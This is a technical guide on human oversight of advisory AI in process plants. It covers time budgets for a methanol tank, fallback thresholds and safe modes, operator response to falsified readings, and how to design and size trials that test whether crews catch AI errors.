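The crew finishes with four minutes to spare. If the operator first spends ten minutes following wrong advice, the crew needs 40 minutes, six more than it has.

Slowing the pump early gives the crew much more time. If the operator halves the pump rate after eight minutes, the remaining 26 minutes become about 52, so the crew has 60 minutes in all. The crew could then lose ten minutes to wrong advice and still have 20 left. Operators can slow the pump before they know the cause, so this should be among the first things they practise.

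Average response times can hide the danger of wrong advice. In the formaldehyde experiment, participants with the AI corrected the nitrogen fault about 3.4 minutes sooner than those without it. If correct advice saves 3.4 minutes and wrong advice adds ten, the AI saves time on average as long as it is wrong in less than about a quarter of cases. But each wrong case would exceed the time limit here unless somebody slowed the pump.

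### Leaving the AI

Fallback is the planned change from AI-supported operation to conventional automatic or manual operation. The nine agencies recommend having thresholds for this change, but each company has to work out its own.

Operators can see some signs of an unreliable AI on its panel, such as a missing input or recommendations that keep reversing. They can find others only by comparing the AI with the plant. For example, an independent pressure reading may disagree with the one the AI uses, or an alarm may sound that the AI's diagnosis does not explain. The formaldehyde system also forecasts the next ten minutes, so operators can check its forecasts against what happens. A single bad forecast may mean little, but several in a row would be a reason to stop relying on the system.

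**Thresholds.** A threshold set too low sends operators back to manual work needlessly, and one set too high delays them in taking over when they should. For the tank, the operator stopped trusting the advice when two pressure readings differed by more than 500 pascals. Suppose the control system compares the readings once a minute and, when both sensors work, the difference is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 100 pascals and is independent from one minute to the next. A threshold of 300 pascals would then produce about 1,400 false alarms a year, while a threshold of 500 would produce about one every three years.

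When no nitrogen is entering, the true pressure falls by about 136 pascals a minute, so raising the threshold from 300 to 500 pascals delays detection by about a minute and a half. That seems a good trade-off for a tank that takes half an hour to reach the danger point. Real sensors drift and their errors persist from one minute to the next, so engineers should work out the threshold from the plant's own records.

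The operator at the controls should be able to take over from the AI without asking anyone. During the ENEOS trial, operators telephoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, and such a call could easily use up the four spare minutes in the tank's time budget. The company also has to make clear that it will not blame operators for a takeover that turns out to be unnecessary. Otherwise they may hesitate even though the procedure allows them to act.

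**Which state to put the plant in.** Switching off the AI does not necessarily leave a safe controller in charge. In the earlier example of the frozen pressure transmitter, it was the conventional controller that closed the nitrogen valve. Returning the tank to that controller would repeat the error. The right fallback depends on what has failed:

| What has failed | Suitable fallback | At the methanol tank |
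|---|---|---|
| The AI's software or reasoning | Conventional automatic control | The ordinary controller sets the nitrogen flow |
| A sensor that the AI and the controller share | Manual control from independent readings | The operator sets the nitrogen flow using the safety system's pressure reading |
| Several readings, or nobody knows what | Reduced production or shutdown | The operator slows or stops the pump and keeps nitrogen available |

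If operators cannot tell which row applies, they should use the last one. They then need independent evidence that the plant has reached the intended state, because a command to stop the pump does not prove that it has stopped.

Before a failed AI goes back into service, someone has to find out why it failed and confirm the repair. One good reading while the plant is quiet is not enough to show that the repair has worked. The shift supervisor and an engineer who understands the AI should both have to agree to its return, because there is seldom any hurry.

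A plant could bring its AI back in stages, using the same phases as a drilling trial offshore Norway. A company tested software that coordinates automated drilling equipment on two wells, which it completed in July 2024 (Drilling Contractor, 2025). In the first phase, the software made recommendations that the driller could not see. In the second, the driller had to approve any change, and in the third, the software sent its recommendations directly to the rig's control system. A plant that uses its AI only as an adviser could stop at the second phase.

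The number of correct recommendations needed before moving on depends on the error rate the company will accept. An AI that is wrong 2 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of giving 150 correct recommendations in a row (0.98^150). A run of that length is therefore fair evidence that the error rate is below 2 per cent, if the cases are independent and typical. A plant with ten upsets a year would need 15 years to collect 150 cases, so engineers have to add recorded and simulated upsets.

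### A temporary safe state for automated drilling

Drilling operations have a similar problem, except that stopping the equipment may also be dangerous. Rodica Mihai of the Norwegian research institute NORCE and her co-authors examine it in *A technical perspective to human oversight in complex drilling automation systems* (2026). In its account of the article, Havtil highlights Safe Mode Management, a method for handling the change from autonomous operation to manual control.

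When something unexpected happens, the system puts the operation into a temporary safe state rather than shutting down abruptly or handing everything to the operator at once. The operator can then assess the situation before taking control. For the tank, the safe state should slow the approach to the danger point while people diagnose the problem, as halving the pump rate does.

A safe mode has to suit the process. At the methanol tank, holding every valve and pump at its current setting would be harmful if the nitrogen valve were shut, because the pump would keep removing liquid. A suitable safe mode would slow or stop the pump and open the backup nitrogen supply. The safe mode should also use sensors and logic that still work when the AI fails, or the fault that makes it necessary could prevent it from starting.

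The article uses three hypothetical scenarios to explain what can go wrong. In the first, an autonomous system makes drilling decisions from uncertain data. The drillers understand too little of what it is doing and struggle to intervene in time.

The second involves managed pressure drilling, a technique for keeping the pressure in a well within narrow limits. An AI-based system controls the pressure while the operator supervises. If the operator cannot see the basis for the system's decisions, their situation awareness may decline. A safe mode could give such an operator time, but they would still need measurements from the well to use it.

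In the third scenario, a language model produces a plan that contains errors, and people misuse it because they do not understand the model's limitations. These errors can enter the operation before drilling begins, so Safe Mode Management may come too late to help, and somebody has to check the plan against independent information about the well.

The scenarios illustrate how an accident could develop but give no evidence of how often this happens. Havtil's account also includes no test of whether drillers regain awareness faster with Safe Mode Management. A company that adopts the idea would have to measure this with its own crews, along with how long the safe state can last before it becomes dangerous.

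Mihai also points out that systems from different suppliers may assess the same situation differently, and asks how to detect such disagreements automatically. A disagreement can be a useful sign that operators should take over from the AI, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they don't need to, because both systems may be using the same faulty readings.

### When an attacker falsifies the readings

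An attacker who changes the readings sent to a control room can mislead the AI and the operator together, so the AI may give wrong advice even when it is working perfectly. Switching to conventional control offers no protection if it uses the same false readings.

The Stuxnet worm, which infected an Iranian nuclear facility in 2010, made the control-room displays imitate normal operation (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019, *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*). A review of incidents in the process industries found 23 infections of equipment used to monitor or control plants (cited in Amazu, Baldissone and Demichela, 2025, *The ‘Human as a Barrier’ in Cybersecurity Incident Response*). Twelve affected monitoring systems, eight control systems and three safety and alarm systems. Because safety systems can also be infected, their readings are a useful but fallible check.

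Operators can detect a crude falsification by comparing related readings, such as a steady tank pressure when no nitrogen is flowing in. If the false readings agree, operators need evidence from outside the affected network. A field operator could read the mechanical pressure gauge at the tank and report by a radio that does not depend on that network.

Adams and colleagues tested how operators respond to falsified readings in a nuclear simulator. Two experienced operators worked as a crew for three days. The researchers analysed two runs with true readings and four in which important readings looked normal although the reactor was losing coolant. Half of the runs involved a stuck relief valve, modelled on the one at Three Mile Island.

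The reactor core had enough cooling in every run. The operators noticed that some indications did not match their actions, and when discussing one scenario afterwards, they joked that it could be a cyber attack. But they explained that their job was to follow the procedures, and that diagnosis usually came after the plant was stable. Automatic safety systems also acted during the runs. Good procedures and automatic protection can evidently keep a plant safe before its operators know what is wrong.

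The study tested only one crew of two operators, who said that five would be normal. They did the runs with true readings first, while they were getting used to the simulator, and changed their approach after the first day. Adams and colleagues acknowledge these limits. A refinery may not have such complete procedures. Nystad (2020) warns in *Humans in incident response* that even nuclear operators can follow a procedure passively when they should also be interpreting the situation and forming hypotheses.

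In a pilot study that Amazu, Baldissone and Demichela summarise, turbine operators at a simulated nuclear plant mistook an attack for an instrument failure. They learned of the attack only when the security team told them, and then lost trust in the displays. Operators who suspect a single faulty instrument may rely on the reading next to it, which could also be false. If they distrust every display, they have no readings to work from. The company should decide in advance which independent readings operators will use during a suspected attack, and have the control room and the security team practise together.

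They also need to practise deciding whether to keep a compromised system running or disable it. *Paralyzed or Compromised* (2024) examines this choice through a real attack. Disconnecting a server may stop the attacker but also remove the controls that keep nitrogen flowing. Cyber Physical Risk Academy's *Incident response in process automation* argues that people should judge every response by its effect on process safety. For the methanol tank, that means making sure the tank is safe before disconnecting anything its protection depends on.

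In one scenario in Havtil's *Guide for ICT security exercises*, control-room operators lose some of their rights to operate the control system. Companies can adapt the scenario and either discuss it around a table or run it as a simulation. A plant with advisory AI could add to the scenario an AI panel that keeps recommending actions based on falsified readings, so that the crew has to decide when to stop using it.

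A planned experiment may provide better evidence about people during cyberattacks. *Psychophysiological Assessment of Acute Stress in Control Room Operators During Cyberattack Conditions* (Adeboboye, Amazu and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan, which uses the simulated formaldehyde plant with engineering students and staff at the Politecnico di Torino, but has no results yet. Participants will work through three scenarios of increasing difficulty, the first for training. Each scenario will include two attacks that make readings falsely high or low.

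The researchers plan to record performance, heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and self-reported stress, and to observe whether participants identify the attack and respond promptly. After several attacks, participants may start to expect another, which would make them more alert than a crew that has never experienced one. The redesigned screen has alarms, trends and contacts for IT, maintenance, management and field staff. The plan mentions no AI recommendations, so the results are unlikely to show what operators do when an attacker has also misled their AI adviser.

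## Testing whether operators' awareness is independent

Operators may still get most of their knowledge of a plant from the AI even if the plant has separate instruments, well-designed advice and regular practice. This is hard to notice because, as long as the AI is right, an operator who assesses the plant independently gives the same answers as one who repeats the AI's output. A company can only tell them apart by testing its crews in situations where the AI is wrong.

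### How researchers measure awareness

Endsley introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in 1988. The examiner freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions, such as whether the tank pressure is rising or falling and when it will reach its limit. The examiner then marks the answers against the simulator's record of the true values. But SAGAT relies on memory, so an operator who knows where to find the nitrogen flow but doesn't remember the figure will score badly. Examiners also cannot freeze a real plant, and after the first freeze in a simulator, operators may start memorising numbers for the next one.

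With the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running and the screens stay on while the examiner questions the operator. The examiner records whether each answer is right and how long it takes. A quick, correct answer suggests that the operator already knew or knew where to look, while a slow one may only mean that the operator was busy. The question can also draw attention to the problem, since anyone asked about the nitrogen flow will probably look at it. Because the AI panel stays in view, the operator can also read the answer from it.

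The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a self-rating. After the task, operators give ten ratings from 1 to 7. Three are about the demands of the situation, four about the attention they could supply and three about how well they understood what was happening. The score is

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply).

This formula can hide a loss of understanding. Suppose an operator working without the AI gives ratings that total 15 for understanding, 15 for demand and 20 for supply, for a score of 20. With the AI the work feels easier, so demand falls to 11, but understanding also falls to 11 and the score stays at 20.

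Looking at the understanding ratings separately would fix the arithmetic, but people cannot rate what they don't know they have missed. The board operator at Texas City thought the level in the tower was falling as it should, so he would have had little reason to give himself a low rating. In the formaldehyde experiment, participants with the AI did worse on the probe questions than those without it but rated themselves about the same.

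One result from that experiment favours self-rating. *Managing the unexpected* used a statistical procedure to select measures that predicted which participants would fail to control an upset, and the procedure selected the SART score but not the SPAM score. However, participants filled in the SART questionnaire after each scenario, when they had a good idea how it had gone, so a low rating may have been a result of the failure. SART can still show which upsets operators find confusing, but not where their knowledge came from.

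The examiner can also record which readings operators consult, using eye-tracking or a log of the screens they open. In the formaldehyde experiment, people who opened more of the plant diagrams made fewer errors, after allowing for the type of fault and other factors. But the number of diagrams opened did not differ reliably between participants with and without the AI, so this count would not have shown the difference in awareness suggested by answers to the probe questions. Some of the students in the spacecraft experiments looked at the right readings without taking them in.

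All of these methods work better if the examiner asks "How do you know?" after each answer. An operator who replies "The flow meter shows zero" has independent evidence, but one who replies "It's on the panel" may not. The examiner can check the reply against the record of what the operator looked at.

### Why a good score with a working AI proves little

Suppose operators who look at the plant answer 90 per cent of the questions correctly. Let b again be the share of cases in which operators simply follow the AI. Their score is b + (1 − b) × 0.9 when the AI is right and (1 − b) × 0.9 when it is wrong.

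| Share of cases in which operators follow the AI | Score with the AI right | Score with the AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 90% | 90% |
| b = 0.3 | 93% | 63% |
| b = 1 | 100% | 0% |

Operators who depend completely on the AI score best while it works. A company that tests awareness only while the AI is working could therefore see its scores improve as its operators become less independent.

The difference between the two scores equals b, so the company can use the test to estimate b. The estimate assumes that operators who look at the plant read it equally well in both cases. If a wrong message also confuses some of them, the difference will include that effect, which the company would want to know about anyway.

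### The same crews under four conditions

A plant needs to see how its own crews cope when the AI is correct, absent, silent and plausibly wrong. In a simulated nitrogen failure, the conditions could be:

| Condition | What the AI panel shows | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Nitrogen supply failed. Switch to backup." | Operators overlook or distrust good advice |
| Absent | Nothing, and the crew knows that the AI is off | Skills have faded or the indications are inadequate |
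| Silent | "Tank normal" | Operators take the lack of a warning as evidence |
| Plausibly wrong | "Pressure controller failed. Set nitrogen flow by hand." | Operators accept a diagnosis without checking it |

The wrong message is realistic because the AI in the formaldehyde experiment at first misdiagnoses a nitrogen supply failure as a controller failure. An operator who followed the message would waste time, since adjusting the valve does nothing when there is no nitrogen.

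Switching the AI off is the easiest test condition to arrange, but it is a poor substitute for conditions in which the AI is silent or wrong. Operators who see a blank panel know they are on their own. A crew could do well with the AI off and still trust a panel that wrongly shows "Tank normal".

If a crew met the same nitrogen failure four times, it would recognise it by the second run. The examiner therefore needs several upsets of similar difficulty, and should rotate the conditions among the crews:

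| Crew | Nitrogen failure | Frozen pressure transmitter | Slow methanol leak | Temperature fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | Absent | Silent | Wrong |
| B | Absent | Silent | Wrong | Correct |
| C | Silent | Wrong | Correct | Absent |
| D | Wrong | Correct | Absent | Silent |

Each upset then appears once under each condition, so a difficult upset does not make one condition look worse than the others. A fifth crew can start the pattern again. The crews should also face the upsets in different orders.

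The simulator has to reproduce shared failures faithfully. If a frozen transmitter misleads the AI, the ordinary pressure trend must freeze as well, as it would in the plant. If the trend stays correct, the test makes the operators look more independent than they are. The examiner should take the AI's wrong messages from errors it has made, or from the believable failures engineers identified when they traced the signals.

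During a test, the examiner should let the run continue without hints and discuss it with the crew afterwards, whereas an instructor in a training drill can stop to explain a mistake. Operators should know that AI errors may occur in some runs, but not which ones, and that managers will not use the results to punish anyone.

### What to record

The examiner should define each measure before the first run:

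| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Time to notice | Time from the start of the upset until an operator describes the problem, or takes a step that makes sense only if they have recognised it |
| Readings checked | The readings an operator looked at before acting, and what the operator took them to mean |
| Wrong advice followed | Wrong recommendations the crew carried out, as a share of all wrong recommendations |
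| Good advice rejected | Correct recommendations the crew refused, as a share of all correct ones |

The time of the first control action is a poor measure of noticing, because an operator who follows the panel can act immediately without knowing anything about the plant. *Managing the unexpected* found no discernible connection between how long participants took to switch to manual control and whether they brought the upset under control.

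The report should show the share of wrong advice the crew followed alongside the share of good advice it rejected. A crew that refuses every recommendation will never follow a wrong one, but it gets no benefit from the AI.

The company also has to decide before the runs what counts as missing an AI error, because an examiner who decides afterward will be tempted to excuse a crew that was only slightly late. In the earlier time budget for the methanol tank, damage became certain about 34 minutes after the alarm, and the backup nitrogen took 12 minutes to open and start. A crew that has neither diagnosed the failed supply nor slowed the pump within 22 minutes of the alarm has therefore missed the error, even if it works out the cause later.

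### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a company wants to show that its operators miss at most 10 per cent of AI errors. This is the failure rate HSE treats as typical of a well-designed alarm and operator response. If the true rate were exactly 10 per cent, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials would be

0.9^n.

If the true miss rate is 10 per cent, the chance of seeing no misses is 5.2 per cent in 28 trials and 4.7 per cent in 29. After 29 trials without a miss, the company can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is no higher than 10 per cent. Only trials in which the AI is silent or wrong count towards the 29.

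If the company allows one miss, it has to add the chance of exactly one, so the condition becomes

0.9^n + n × 0.1 × 0.9^(n−1) ≤ 0.05.

The smallest n that satisfies this is 46. Although it takes longer, a test that allows a miss is fairer to good operators:

| Misses allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if operators really miss 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 88% |

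The company has to choose one of these rows in advance. If it plans 29 trials but would extend them to 46 after a single miss, operators who miss 10 per cent of AI errors have about a 7 per cent chance of passing, instead of less than 5. Stronger claims soon become impractical to test. Showing that operators miss at most 1 per cent takes 299 trials without a miss, so a plant that takes credit for such a low figure almost certainly hasn't tested it.

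The calculation assumes that all trials are independent, but repeated trials on the same people are not. If one crew does all 29, the result provides no evidence about the other four. Six trials on each of the five crews make 30 and cover everybody, but a crew with no misses in six has shown only that its own miss rate is below about 39 per cent, so one weak crew could easily pass.

The results are weaker still as evidence about crews that have not taken the test, including the plant's own crews after staff changes. Members of a crew share habits, so their results tend to be alike. If m is the number of trials per crew and r the correlation between results within a crew, statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as

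total trials / [1 + (m − 1) × r].

If each crew completes six trials and the assumed correlation between trials by the same crew is 0.3, 30 trials are equivalent to 12 independent ones. If there are no misses, this supports a claim that the miss rate is at most 22 per cent.

Crews also learn during the test. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, most of the students who had only been warned overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, but far fewer overlooked the second. Averaging the two rates would have hidden the difference between unsuspecting and alert operators. The first AI error a crew meets in a session is the best guide to what it would do on an ordinary shift, so the company should report results for first errors separately.

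A crew that expects an AI error will look for one. If operators miss 2 per cent of errors when they suspect a test but 20 per cent on a quiet night, they have a 56 per cent chance of completing 29 test trials without a miss, and the company would then understate the quiet-night miss rate by a factor of two. The examiner can reduce this effect by hiding the errors among runs in which the AI is right. With an AI error in one run out of four, 29 trials take 116 runs. At half an hour each, that is about 12 hours for each of five crews, or a year and a half of the quarterly two-hour exercises suggested earlier.

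Even a perfect result covers only the kinds of AI error that the examiner thought of.

### Models that infer awareness from behaviour

Because tests take so long, researchers have looked for ways to estimate operators' awareness or predict their errors continuously. *Managing the unexpected* describes a model that uses records a control system already keeps, since operators may find eye-trackers and other wearable sensors intrusive. The model uses the type of fault, the number of alarms, the diagrams a participant opens and their other actions to estimate whether they will fail to control the upset. The data come from 87 participants in the formaldehyde experiments, with and without AI support.

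The model classified 89.5 per cent of runs correctly. On average, each test set had 82 runs, of which 23 ended in failure, and the model identified about 18 of those. Predicting success every time would have been right in 72 per cent of runs. The paper's success rates imply that predicting from the fault alone, with success for both tank faults and failure for the temperature fault, would be right about 82 per cent of the time. The operators' behaviour and the alarm count therefore add only seven or eight percentage points to that, and in a real upset nobody would be able to tell the model which fault had occurred.

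The most informative input was the number of alarms over the whole run, which is known only when the run ends, too late for a warning. In the temperature fault, failure meant that the reactor reached its highest temperature alarm, which presumably also added to the count. Using only the first few minutes of data would be a fairer test.

In *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the awareness of nuclear operators. They took 11 influences on awareness, such as training, stress and task complexity, from 212 reports of events at Chinese nuclear plants between 2007 and 2021. They built a network of probabilities from these influences, which also uses skin conductance as a sign of stress and pupil size as a sign of attention. They tested it on 41 people, 33 of them licensed operators, who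 dealt with a simulated leak in a steam generator tube.

The network's estimates were within about 2 per cent of the SAGAT scores. However, the average SAGAT score moved only from 0.791 to 0.778 during the scenario, and a constant guess of 0.78 would have been closer than the network's estimate at every point. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the network can detect a crew losing track of the plant. The paper also describes two pauses for SAGAT questions but lists scores at four points, without explaining the other two.

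Chen and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict operators' SART answers, with an average error of 13.8 per cent for overall awareness. They conclude that it could replace the questionnaire. But a model trained on self-ratings can at best predict how aware operators feel, even if they feel well informed while following a wrong AI. Neither team tested its model on people deliberately given wrong advice by an AI.

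### Whether the monitor fails with the AI

A company might use such a model to watch for operators who have stopped checking the AI. It would then have to trace the model's inputs, as it would for any other indication.

Suppose the methanol tank's pressure transmitter freezes and the AI panel shows "Tank normal". The low-pressure alarm depends on the same transmitter, so it stays silent. A monitor that treats many alarms as a sign of trouble would estimate a low risk of error just when the crew is likely to make one. The same would happen if the AI wrongly filtered out alarms and the monitor counted only those that remained.

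Wearable sensors do not depend on the tank's transmitter, but they can still give false reassurance. Operators who believe the tank is normal have no reason to feel stressed. In the network Chen and colleagues built, low stress is a sign of good awareness, so a calm, misinformed crew could get a high score.

These monitors may help show when a crew is overloaded or which upsets need more practice. A company should not count one as a protection layer or use it to justify fewer tests. A better check on independence would compare what operators believe with evidence from outside the AI. For example, an operator could predict the tank pressure in ten minutes' time, and ten minutes later the basic control system could compare the prediction with the safety system's reading. This would be easy to try, though nobody appears to have tested it.

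### How a reviewer could judge a plant's claim

*CRIOP* (Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) describes a control-room review method that Norwegian offshore companies have used since 1990. Operators, designers and managers go through checklists together and then work through accident scenarios. The meetings usually take two to five days, and the whole review takes 10 to 30 working days. The 2025 edition has an appendix by Barry Kirwan with 50 questions about people working with AI. Kirwan calls the guidance preliminary because he adapted it mainly from aviation, and he advises reviewing it within one to two years.

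The checklists have boxes for "yes" and "no", but a reviewer should ask for the evidence behind each "yes". Suppose a company claims that its operators would recognise a nitrogen failure without the AI:

| Subject of Kirwan's question | Weak answer | Convincing answer |
|---|---|---|
| A display whose inputs the AI does not filter | The ordinary pressure trend is on the main screen | Engineers traced the safety system's pressure from sensor to separate display |
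| Awareness after a handover or unexpected AI shutdown | Operators rated their awareness highly | Every crew answered probe questions with the AI off |
| Training to recognise wrong AI output | Everyone attended a course | The company has results from runs with the AI silent and wrong |
| Enough staff for fallback | There is a staffing plan | The smallest night crew took over within the time limit |
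| Preventing loss of skill | Practice is on the calendar | Records of unaided first attempts show no decline |

Kirwan asks for simulations to measure operators' awareness when the AI hands over or shuts down, but not for the same measurement while the AI keeps running and is wrong. He also wants tests to ensure that the operator and the AI stay "on the same page". Such tests are sensible when the AI is right, but a crew that agrees with a wrong AI would also pass them. A reviewer should add the silent and wrong conditions to his questions.

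*Human Machine Interface (HMI)* (2025) is a guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation for its own inspectors. It has an appendix on systems that help operators detect faults, diagnose them or plan a response. The guide does not apply to refineries, but much of it would suit them. Inspectors may look at how a company keeps operators' trust in line with the system's reliability, so that operators neither follow the system without independent verification nor ignore it. Inspectors can also ask how operators stay familiar with backup systems, and ask for a demonstration that operators can switch to those systems before any harm results.

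ONR is firmer than Kirwan about response time. Its guide advises that operators should not have to respond rapidly when such a system fails, because they may need time to work out what is happening. In the frozen-transmitter example, the safety instrumented system stopped the methanol pump after about seven minutes. A reviewer following this advice would want that automatic trip to protect the tank and would not accept a claim that operators could always intervene first.

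The guide also calls for a clear signal when the system's performance falls outside set limits. A frozen sensor may not trigger one, so the reviewer still needs to see what operators do when no signal comes.

ONR expects a company's reliability claim for an alarm system to include the person who responds to the alarm. The company can support the claim with evidence from a comparable system, or with trials if the system is new. Few plants have a comparable record for AI advice, so trials are the obvious choice.

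Suppose the company's crews missed one error in 30 trials with the AI silent or wrong, and the company claims a miss rate of at most 10 per cent. Even if the trials were independent, one miss in 30 supports only a limit of about 15 per cent. The reviewer should reject the claim and ask for a new series, with the number of trials and permitted misses fixed beforehand. Until then, the company should not take credit for the operators as an independent protection layer in upsets that the AI could cause or hide.

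### Evidence to ask for, and signs of erosion

A reviewer should ask for:

- the route of each independent indication from sensor to screen, with anything it shares with the AI marked
- results for every crew with the AI correct, absent, silent and wrong, including the number of trials and misses
- the shares of wrong advice followed and good advice rejected
- the definition of a miss and the pass mark, both dated before the test
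- proof that the test followed the latest significant change to the AI, the screens or the crews.

Independence can fade between tests as operators get used to a reliable AI. ONR recommends continuing reviews for this reason, and warns that other tasks may take over operators' attention until they look at the system only when it prompts them. Managers should watch for these signs:

- Operators accept nearly everything. If an AI is wrong 2 per cent of the time and operators accepted its last 500 recommendations, they probably followed about ten wrong ones.
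- They accept recommendations faster than anyone could read the independent instruments.
- Shift logs repeat the AI's diagnosis without any plant readings.
- Independent gauges wait longer for repair, or field operators skip their rounds.
- Managers postpone practice without the AI, or give control-room staff other work because the AI has made the job easier.
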